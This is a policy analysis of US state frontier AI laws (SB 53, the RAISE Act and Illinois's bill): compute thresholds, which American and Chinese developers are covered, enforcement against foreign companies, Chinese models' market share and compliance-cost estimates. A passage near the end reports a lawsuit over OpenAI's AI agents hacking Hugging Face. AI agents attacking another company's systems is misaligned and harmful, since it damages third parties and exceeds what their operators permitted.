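*C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

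The formula uses active parameters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The formula omits some computation, such as the comparisons a model makes between tokens in a long text, but no plausible correction would raise the total thirtyfold. Even if all of the model's 671 billion parameters had been active, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25, still below the threshold.

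If a company does not publish these figures, an outsider can sometimes estimate them by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the training run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

All three state laws count the computing used for the original training run plus any used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer makes to the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training program adjusts it according to how well it did, which can take a great deal of computing. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. A model could also reach the threshold after release, through a series of updates.

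The laws count the computing used to train a particular model, so the natural reading is that they exclude failed runs and the small experiments that informed its design. CSIS mentions that hundreds of experiments preceded the final training run of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. A laboratory could therefore use well over 10^26 operations in a year without training a frontier model.

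### Chinese models against the threshold

The formula also shows how large a model would have to be to cross the line, before any reinforcement learning:

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 37 billion (as in DeepSeek-V3) | 450 trillion |
| 50 billion | 333 trillion |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 200 billion | 83 trillion |
| 500 billion | 33 trillion |

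Newer Chinese models to test against this table include DeepSeek V4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5 series. Such a model would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations in its original training run only if its product of active parameters and tokens were thirty times DeepSeek-V3's. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would only quadruple DeepSeek-V3's product. A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would use 9 × 10^24 operations in its original run, an eleventh of the threshold. Its developer would have to use about ten times that much additional compute on reinforcement learning to reach 10^26.

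A model's total parameter count can be a misleading guide to its training compute. Developers often advertise this total, which can exceed a trillion in a mixture of experts. But a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about as much training compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

Public evidence so far suggests that Chinese models are below the 10^26 threshold. CSIS used estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing used to train notable models, and found three models above the threshold in May 2026, none of them Chinese. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or the latest GLM-5 model could still be above it, because the count excludes models released after May and those whose developers disclose too little for an estimate. The largest unknown is how much computing went into reinforcement learning, which a developer can leave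 undisclosed even if it publishes a model's size and token count. Even if one of these models has crossed the threshold, an American state might not be able to enforce its law against the developer.

### American developers above the threshold

The three models in CSIS's count are Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, and GPT-4.5, from OpenAI. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only these two developers. Its report contains some errors about the laws, including a start date for SB 53 that is a year late, but these don't affect the count, which comes from Epoch. However, the count is weak support for CSIS's conclusion about which companies are covered.

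All three models came out between February and July 2025. Missing data is a more likely explanation for the absence of later models than a ten-month halt in the growth of training runs. If the list were complete, no developer would have released another model above 10^26 in the ten months to May 2026, and Anthropic would never have trained one. Yet CSIS itself says that Anthropic's Mythos, released to a restricted group in April 2026, reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities and led the White House to consider government review before release. These capabilities suggest, but don't prove, that training Mythos took more than 10^26 operations.

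The gap arises because an outside estimate requires either a model's size and token count or the number of chips and the length of the run. A company that publishes neither may not appear in the count even if its model used five times the threshold. The company knows the actual figure, and its legal duties depend on that figure rather than on Epoch's estimate. The laws also cover a developer once it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26, which a public list of released models cannot show.

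Other evidence suggests that the thresholds cover more developers. CSIS mentions that Google and OpenAI have published frontier AI frameworks. A published framework is only moderate evidence that a company is covered, since the company may have written it years before training a model of this size. It is stronger evidence if the company says it uses the framework to comply with SB 53, because only large frontier developers have to publish one. CSIS also reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five American developers to test their frontier models' capabilities before release.

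| Developer | Estimated compute | Other evidence | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 above 10^26 | Published framework; federal testing agreement | Large frontier developer |
| xAI | Grok 3 and Grok 4 above 10^26 | Federal testing agreement | Large frontier developer |
| Google | None above 10^26 in the count | Published framework; federal testing agreement | Almost certainly a large frontier developer |
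| Anthropic | None above 10^26 in the count | Federal testing agreement; described as a frontier model developer in the Assembly committee's analysis | Almost certainly a large frontier developer |
| Meta | None above 10^26 in the count | CSIS groups it with the few firms able to keep building larger models | Probably a large frontier developer |
| Microsoft | None above 10^26 in the count | Federal testing agreement | Uncertain |

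All six of these developers meet the revenue threshold. It applies to gross revenue from all of a company's business in the preceding calendar year, so Google's advertising revenue counts as much as its AI sales. The revenue of affiliates also counts, meaning companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies with the same owner. For xAI, this includes the revenue of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

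New York should soon provide better evidence. From January 2027 the state, like Illinois, will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires the oversight office to publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such list. New York's will show which companies consider themselves covered, and a company's absence would also be informative, but the list will not show how much computing each company used.

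### Start-ups, universities and application companies

Most companies that call themselves AI companies have never trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers under New York's law if they only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them. This includes companies that use a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. For example, a hospital software firm that sends questions to an OpenAI model has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue.

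Fine-tuning someone else's model is slightly less clear. Suppose that a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^22 operations to adapt it to legal documents. The better reading of SB 53 is that it does not cover the start-up. The copy held by AGORA defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and the start-up itself used one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The wording leaves some doubt because the laws add the original training run to later modifications, which could make the adapted model a frontier model and the start-up its developer.

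Some start-ups could cross the compute threshold before they have much revenue. A company with $2 billion from investors and no customers could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Doing so would make it a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have only the lighter duties. If its revenue passed $500 million during 2027, the heavier duties would generally apply from the start of 2028.

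The smaller frontier developers also face little threat of punishment. The penalty clause in New York's amended act covers only violations by large frontier developers. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes California's clause the same way. A start-up below the revenue line therefore has to write a short report for each model and be able to recognize a serious incident. These duties would be unlikely to delay a release.

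Universities fall outside the thresholds mainly because they cannot afford to train models that large. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. SB 53 has no exemption for universities, as Gluck and Morrison Foerster point out. Many large research universities have revenue of more than $500 million a year, so a Californian one that trained a model above the threshold could face the same duties as Google. This is unlikely for now, because a single training run would cost perhaps $139 million.

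If these laws slow American AI, they must therefore do so mainly by slowing a few of the richest technology companies in the world.

### How coverage grows

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company may release several frontier models a year.

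In May 2026, around fifteen models were below the 10^26 threshold but above 10^25 operations, according to Epoch estimates cited by CSIS. The developer of any of these would need at most ten times as much computing to cross the threshold with its next model. A company whose largest training run grew fourfold each year would go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months.

The same arithmetic applies to Chinese developers. At fourfold growth a year, a company that started at DeepSeek-V3's level in December 2024 would reach the threshold in about two and a half years, around the middle of 2027. The growth rate is an assumption, and a shortage of chips could make it much slower. But Chinese models, which are absent from the public count in 2026, may later join it even if their developers still have far less computing power than the largest American companies.

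In 2024, only the leading laboratories could contemplate a training run of 10^26 operations. As the price of computing falls, companies well behind the frontier will also be able to afford one. The revenue test will still exempt the smaller ones from the heavier duties, but those duties will apply to a large bank or carmaker that trains its own general-purpose model at this scale, because revenue from loans or cars counts too.

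### Capable models below the threshold

Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, applies equally to SB 53. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods and data let developers get the same capability with less compute, and distillation lets a small model acquire some of the abilities of a large one. A model can also do better after release by using more compute on each question, which the thresholds do not count.

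CSIS gives the purported cost of DeepSeek's R1 model as only $6 million, though the company seems to have spent much more on the work that led to it. R1's release worried American legislators, and CSIS thinks it probably prompted the distillation clause in the original RAISE Act. That clause counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million.

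The distillation clause in New York's original act would not have worked well against a company like DeepSeek. The act's duties fell only on a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for the final training runs of frontier models. A company whose one distilled model cost $6 million would have been $94 million short. The clause would mainly have brought in cheaper models from companies that the act already covered. CSIS also criticizes the clause because cheap and capable models might come from techniques other than distillation. New York's legislators dropped the clause in the amended act.

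Other jurisdictions have tried to cover cheaper models. The European Union's AI Act applies its heavier duties to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and lets the European AI Office designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. By CSIS's count, the lower threshold would cover about eighteen models instead of three. DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below it and would be covered only if the office designated it. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing if their developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. This test would be more likely to cover an efficient developer with a large research budget, but outsiders would find such spending even harder to check than training compute.

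Compute is a reasonable measure despite these faults, because a company can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can reliably measure a model's dangerous capabilities until the model exists. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all small firms without anyone having to test their products. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

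A Chinese developer that matched American models with a thirtieth of the computing would fall below SB 53's threshold, so it would escape the law even if California could enforce it abroad. That would make the burden less equal, as critics of the laws suppose. But an American developer could use the same efficient methods to stay below the threshold. Even a company that the law covers does not have to publish a transparency report for a new model below the threshold. The duties fall on the largest training runs rather than on American models as such, though for now most of those runs are American.

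SB 53 requires an annual review to keep its thresholds from becoming outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds, and whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which is hard when the threshold is based on secret compute figures.

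The review can narrow the law as well as broaden it. If models trained with 10^26 operations become common and cause no serious incidents, the department could recommend raising the threshold to 10^27, which would exempt companies that had fallen behind the frontier. It could instead recommend basing coverage on capability, or setting lower thresholds for distilled models.

In either case, the department can only advise. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds from 2027, although the $100 million cost test would have remained. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. The Assembly committee lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. New York's oversight office will include any recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028, and Illinois's engrossed bill provides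 for similar reports from 2029. New York's office can also write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the 10^26 compute threshold.

An annual review is too slow to deal with a sudden advance in cheap models. If California's department recommended a new definition in January 2027 and the legislature passed it that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. A model like R1 could be released, spread worldwide and become obsolete within that year.

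## Whether the laws reach Chinese developers

People who make the race argument assume that state laws leave Chinese developers untouched. For now, the compute threshold alone probably exempts them, because public estimates put no Chinese model above 10^26 operations. Once a Chinese model crosses that line, the laws' reach will depend on whether each statute's wording covers the developer, whether the state's courts have jurisdiction over it, and whether the state can collect a penalty if the developer refuses to pay.

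### What the statutes cover

SB 53 has no territorial limit and does not require a frontier developer to have an office, staff or customers in California. In a client note, *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the law firm Baker Botts expects the state to apply the law to companies that sell AI products there, as it applies other laws to businesses with "sufficient contacts with the state". Crowell & Moring reads all three state laws more broadly, as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world.

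Neither reading covers a model that a Chinese company trains in China and releases only there. Taken literally, SB 53 would require a transparency report even for that model. But California's courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, kept the original act's limit to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. "Operating" is the broadest of these terms because it covers a model running on a server in Buffalo even if its developer has never dealt with anyone in New York.

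*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement giving its principal place of business as well as any New York offices, so the legislators evidently expected filings from companies based elsewhere. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years, which some Chinese companies might dislike more than the fee. After a hearing, the state can charge "any person" who deploys a model without a required filing $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Only large frontier developers have to file, however, so an American cloud company that hosts a Chinese model but has trained none of its own probably wouldn't owe this penalty.

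### How affiliates change a Chinese company's status

Because affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, a Chinese company's duties can depend on who owns it. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each take in at least tens of billions of dollars a year from shopping, games or advertising, so any of them would become a large frontier developer when it began training a frontier model.

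Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains the same model, earns $200 million a year from subscriptions and has no affiliates. Like an American start-up of that size, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties and would face no penalty for neglecting them. If a company with $50 billion in revenue then bought a controlling stake, the laboratory would have the same duties as Google.

SB 53 uses control to determine whether companies are affiliates, but it does not define the term. A minority stake would not usually amount to control, so Alibaba's investment in Moonshot AI would matter only if it let Alibaba direct the company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total. DeepSeek and High-Flyer are both private, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether their combined revenue exceeds $500 million.

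### Whether a state court has power over the company

"Sufficient contacts" refers to a constitutional rule. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the US Supreme Court has let a state's courts hear most claims against an outside company only if the company deliberately dealt with that state and the claim relates to those dealings. A product that merely ends up in the state may not be enough. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker sued an English manufacturer after injuring his hand in one of its metal-cutting machines. The company sold its machines in the United States through an independent distributor and had sought customers across the country, but the Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over it.

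A Chinese company that runs an app for Californians has closer ties to the state. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company in California because it had allegedly put tracking software on his phone there. The court allowed the suit even though the company treated Californians like everyone else. By that reasoning, a Chinese developer with many paying users in California could probably be sued there over the model it sold them.

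A federal statute would make it easier to establish jurisdiction over Chinese developers. When a claim arises under federal law and no single state has jurisdiction over a foreign company, a federal court can consider the company's dealings with the whole country. This is an advantage of the federal standard that opponents of state laws want, at least if it includes duties worth enforcing.

The Constitution also limits state regulation by giving Congress power over interstate and foreign trade. Courts infer that states may not discriminate against such trade or burden it excessively, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. States still have room to regulate products made elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers had raised them. A rule that a developer must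 publish a report before offering a model to Californians resembles that ban. Applying SB 53's duties on internal use to a Chinese company would be harder to defend, because those duties concern what the company does in its own offices, which may be in Beijing.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's scope clause could help the act survive such a challenge, and that California's SB 53 has no such clause. A court could make up for the missing clause by reading SB 53 to apply only to models offered in California. States would take a greater legal risk if they tried to correct the imbalance by regulating only Chinese developers, because courts are more suspicious of state laws that interfere with foreign trade or foreign policy.

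Before a case can start, the state must formally deliver its complaint to the company. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, and does not accept delivery by mail. The papers must go through its Ministry of Justice, which often takes many months and can refuse a request that it considers a threat to China's sovereignty or security. If six months pass without a reply, the treaty lets an American court give judgment anyway, under certain conditions. The state can avoid this process by delivering the papers to the developer's American subsidiary, if it has one that state law treats as its agent, as the Supreme Court held in *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988). Alibaba and Tencent would therefore be easier to reach than a laboratory whose only office is in Hangzhou.

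### Whether the state could collect

If a developer's assets are all in China, a California penalty would almost certainly go unpaid. Chinese courts enforce some foreign judgments in commercial disputes, but courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's fines.

A state has more leverage over a developer with property in the United States. Tencent owns Riot Games, a video game company in Los Angeles, and Alibaba operates data centers in Silicon Valley. A state that won a judgment could seize the developer's own property in the state, and could often claim money that customers or an app store owed it. But affiliates do not automatically share the debt, even though their revenue counts toward the threshold. If one Tencent company trained the model and another owned Riot, California would have to persuade a court to disregard the separation between them.

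Even a penalty that the state collected might have little effect. The maximum of $1 million per violation is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The fine would be small for Google too, and a court order or bad publicity would matter more to it. A Chinese company with little American business would have less reason to fear either.

App stores and cloud providers may offer more leverage than the fine because they have staff and property in the United States. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open weights. SB 53 does not give California the power to order an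 app store or cloud provider to drop a model, so the state would need another law or the provider's cooperation.

### State action so far

No Chinese developer appears to have published a frontier AI framework or transparency report to comply with SB 53. The statute requires covered companies to post both on their websites, so probably no Chinese developer considers itself covered. That does not mean any of them is breaking the law, since it requires nothing of a company whose models are all below the threshold. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, so a Chinese developer could have filed one without the public knowing. New York's filing requirement has not yet taken effect. Chinese developers work with regulators at home. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the companies that drafted a voluntary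 Chinese security standard for generative AI, though the standard does not mention frontier risks.

No state appears to have used a frontier AI law against a Chinese developer either, but states do pursue Chinese companies under other laws. In early 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, told DeepSeek that it was violating the state's privacy act. He also demanded that Apple and Google hand over their own analyses of the app and the documents DeepSeek had given them, according to his office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Announces Investigation into DeepSeek*. No penalty appears to have followed, but the demands show how a state can get information about a Chinese developer from American companies it can easily reach.

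A year later Texas sued Temu, a shopping app with Chinese ties, for deceptive marketing and illegal data collection. At least four other states had already sued it, according to KSAT's *Texas sues online retailer Temu, known for dramatic discounts and privacy concerns* (2026). National Law Review's *Texas Attorney General Announces Investigation into Drone Company* (2026) reports five Texas lawsuits that month against companies with purported ties to China. KSAT reports that Paxton filed the suits during early voting in his Senate primary. Politics may therefore make some attorneys general eager to sue Chinese developers, but these cases do not yet show that a state can collect from a company in China.

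California has had a much easier time starting a case against an American developer. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, the company's home city, over the hacking of another company, Hugging Face, by OpenAI's AI agents in July. He had opened a formal investigation only in September. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents had belonged to a laboratory in Beijing, delivering the complaint alone might have taken as long as the investigation did.

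California can sue OpenAI more easily than Alibaba because OpenAI is in California, but SB 53 did not create this difference in legal exposure. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which depends on a frontier AI law.

### Three ways to sell a Chinese model

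An American can use a Chinese model through the developer's own app or API, through an American cloud company that hosts its open weights, or inside an American product built on it. The duties and the chance of enforcement differ. The table assumes that the Chinese model is above the threshold:

| Sales route | Who has the duties under SB 53 | Chance of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's own app or API | The Chinese developer | Fair if it has American assets, otherwise poor |
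| Open weights on an American cloud | The Chinese developer; the cloud company has none | Poor |
| American product built on the model | The Chinese developer, for the original model; the American company if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, and possibly below that | Poor against the Chinese developer, good against the American company |

The simplest case is a Chinese developer that offers its model through its own app. The developer makes the model available to Californians, charges some of them and can see where they are. If the company is large enough to face penalties, California can reasonably argue that the law applies and that its courts have jurisdiction.

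SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so a developer that posts its model's weights online has deployed the model. But an American company that only hosts the model has no duty under the law. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*, reports that the American company Ollama began offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its cloud service in August 2026. Ollama advertised that it hosted the model in the United States and Europe and kept no customer data.

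That arrangement addresses a common worry about Chinese models, that users' data will end up in China. It also weakens a state's case against the developer. Moonshot could argue that it posted a file for the whole world and that Ollama brought it to California, much as the English manufacturer blamed its distributor for the sale in New Jersey. The argument would be weaker if Moonshot had a contract with the host and took a share of the revenue, and the state could also seize those payments.

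Users may not know about the third route. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. According to 一色, within a day an outside developer found an identifier in its traffic that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. One of Cursor's founders admitted that the company should have disclosed its use of Kimi. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it said that it had built on the same Chinese model.

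Cursor, an American company, reportedly spent 85 percent of the computing for Composer 2.5 on its own additional training, or 5.7 times as much as had gone into the Chinese model it built on. If that model had taken a hypothetical 2 × 10^25 operations, Cursor's additional training would have taken 1.1 × 10^26. Cursor would then be a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report, while the Chinese company, at a fifth of the threshold, would have no obligations. The laws can therefore place the duty on an American company even when its product is built on a Chinese model.

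States have other ways to act against an American company that hides where its model comes from. One of the February lawsuits described by the National Law Review alleges that a robotics company misled Texans by not disclosing that its drones used hardware and software from a firm with purported ties to China. A similar claim against an AI company would be plausible, but the company could avoid it by naming the model, without publishing anything about the model's risks.

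### How much American companies use Chinese models

Whether state laws apply to Chinese models matters little for market share unless many Americans use those models. The most widely quoted evidence that they do comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models handled more than 30 percent of its traffic every week from February 8, 2026, and peaked at 46 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Their average the year before was 11 percent. Their share among American companies reached 58 percent in July, according to figures that 一色 cites. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by the week ending November 22, Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled worldwide.

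These numbers overstate how much the whole American market uses Chinese models. OpenRouter attracts people who compare models and switch between them, and a large company with a direct OpenAI contract does not appear in its data. A survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures is a better guide to spending. It covered nearly 400 AI leaders at American companies, who together controlled more than $4 billion in AI spending. According to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news report, 89 percent of their spending on open models went to Chinese ones. But open models made up only 4 percent of their total model spending, so Chinese open models accounted for about 3.6 percent of it.

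Chinese models' share of spending understates their share of use because they are cheaper. An OpenRouter employee quoted by The Decoder puts the discount at 60 to 90 percent. If the surveyed companies paid that much less per token for Chinese open models than for other models, the 3.6 percent of spending would buy between 8 and 27 percent of their tokens. This range is rough but probably a better guide to ordinary American companies than OpenRouter's 58 percent.

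The companies that switched did so mainly to save money. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was paying more for AI each month than for its entire staff. In June it changed its default model from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, which it says cut its model costs by about 95 percent. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending while its use of AI kept growing. 凤凰网 reports both cases and adds that the Chinese model companies are not the ones profiting from this demand. A state trying to collect a penalty from them would therefore have less money in the United States to seize.

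A price gap this large would exist with or without SB 53. The law could affect these choices if it delayed an American model and customers tried a Chinese one while they waited. The newsletter AI Central's *The Undercut* claims that something like this happened in June 2026, when federal export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days and American companies' use of Chinese models surged. But the surge could have happened without the suspension, because a cheap new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also came out that month. Its daily token volume on Vercel, an American hosting platform, grew 27-fold in a week. The suspension was also a complete withdrawal by federal order rather than a late launch under a state law. After a late launch, customers who can change models by editing a setting can change back to the American one.

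### Whether deployment rules bind both sides

A state rule on AI models treats American and Chinese developers equally only if the state can enforce it against both. Supporters of safety rules can answer the race argument by saying that if California requires a report before anyone offers a frontier model there, a Chinese company must publish one too, and neither side gains an advantage. This argument works for products such as cars, because a state can stop a dealer from selling them. But a model can enter the state as a download, and SB 53 gives California no way to take it off the market.

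The European Union's AI Act comes closer to binding both American and Chinese developers. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must generally first appoint a representative there, which gives the regulator someone to contact. Some open-source models are exempt, but the most powerful ones are not. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

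The EU also deals more directly with resellers like those in America. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes Europe from a model's distribution and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider. No state law has an equivalent rule. The EU's approach remains largely untested because the act scheduled the Commission's power to fine these providers to begin only in August 2026. It also cannot stop Europeans from downloading open weights.

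The AI Alliance objected that, under New York's 2025 bill, foreign developers outside its scope could still sell their models in the United States without disclosing how they had made them. That was likely, and it still is while Chinese models stay below the threshold. But a Chinese company the size of Alibaba would lose its exemption if it trained a large enough model. The objection supports wider coverage or better enforcement as much as it supports having no law.

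Even if California enforced its rules perfectly, they would also affect American and Chinese developers unequally. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state and earn much of their money in the United States, so they cannot realistically avoid SB 53. A Chinese developer can launch at home on schedule and enter California later, or leave the American market to companies that host its weights. In either case, a deployment rule would not delay its research. If it withdrew its own app, American developers might gain customers, which would help them in a race for market share.

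When estimating the relative slowdown, it is therefore reasonable to assume that state laws do not directly delay Chinese developers. This assumption favors the race argument, but it does not establish how long the laws delay American developers.

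## Estimates of what compliance costs

Nobody appears to have estimated how many days a state frontier AI law delays a developer. The published estimates are in staff hours or dollars, so they measure burden, not delay. They are still useful because a law that consumed a large share of a developer's budget or staff could plausibly slow it down.

### Hours under the RAISE Act

The most specific estimate for a frontier law comes from *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart gave several leading language models the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act and asked how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year.

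Claude's answer, the *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, is close to the top of the first-year range and matches the top of the range for later years. It lists the hours for each duty:

| Duty | First year (hours) | Each later year (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 |
| Records of tests and protocols | 200–300 | 100–150 |
| Publication and reports to the state | 150–200 | 60–80 |
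| Work with an outside auditor | 300–400 | 200–280 |
| Incident reporting | 100–150 | 50–80 |
| Protections for employees | 200–250 | 60–80 |
| Legal and compliance staff | 400–500 | 200–250 |
| Duties before training | 150–200 | 50–75 |
| Sum of these rows | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 |
| Total that Claude gave | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 |

The rows do not add up to Claude's totals. The difference is small for the first year, but the upper total for later years includes 485 hours that do not correspond to any listed duty. The page's content is also labeled as unverified.

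The estimate is for a bill that differs from the law New York enacted. The enacted law requires no outside audit, which removes 300 to 400 hours from the first year's total. But Claude's list omits the transparency report that all three state laws now require with each new frontier model. A developer that released six such models a year and spent 100 hours on each report would need another 600 hours.

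Rinehart (2025) had tried the same method on three other rules a few months earlier, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* He compared the models' answers with official estimates and concluded that governments may systematically underestimate compliance costs. His results support this only partly, because some of ChatGPT's answers were lower than the official figures. More importantly, he did not compare either set of numbers with the hours that companies actually spent, so the models' answers may be the wrong ones. He calls all of the estimates "heroic" and offers the models' answers as a rough check.

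### The Commerce Department's estimate

An official estimate exists for a federal rule with the same compute threshold as the state laws. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to report to it quarterly if they planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations or had a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2024). They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about their training plans, security and safety test results.

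The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and it thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. Rinehart divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours each, which is the lowest average consistent with the bureau's estimates. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

Three trade groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites Peko Wan, the head of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, who estimated the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. At $395 an hour, that would pay for about 1,440 to 2,060 hours. But her company does not train frontier models, and the trade groups represent companies that would have had to file the reports.

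The language models' estimates for the same rule ranged from 280 hours in the first year (ChatGPT) to 1,140 (Claude), with Grok at 380. Official estimates of paperwork have also been unreliable. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and, according to Rinehart, found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### From hours to dollars

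Two hourly rates from Rinehart's article can be used to convert hours into dollars. The lower rate, $100.61, is the wage for lawyers in California's official analysis of its privacy rules. The higher rate, $395, comes from a website where contractors report what they charge. It is for front-end engineers, who build the parts of a website that users see, so it is only a rough stand-in for expensive outside help.

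| Estimate | Hours | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Cost at $395 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first year, low | 1,070 | $108,000 | $423,000 |
| RAISE Act, first year, high | 2,810 | $283,000 | $1.11 million |
| RAISE Act, later year, low | 280 | $28,000 | $111,000 |
| RAISE Act, later year, high | 1,600 | $161,000 | $632,000 |
| Commerce rule, 15 companies | 333 | $34,000 | $132,000 |

Top law firms charge more than either rate. But even at $1,500 an hour, the highest estimate of 2,810 hours would cost $4.2 million.

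The original RAISE Act applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. For a developer that trained one such model in a year, 2,810 hours of compliance work would add 0.3 to 1.1 percent to the cost of training. For a company that had just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold, the same hours would cost 0.06 to 0.22 percent of revenue.

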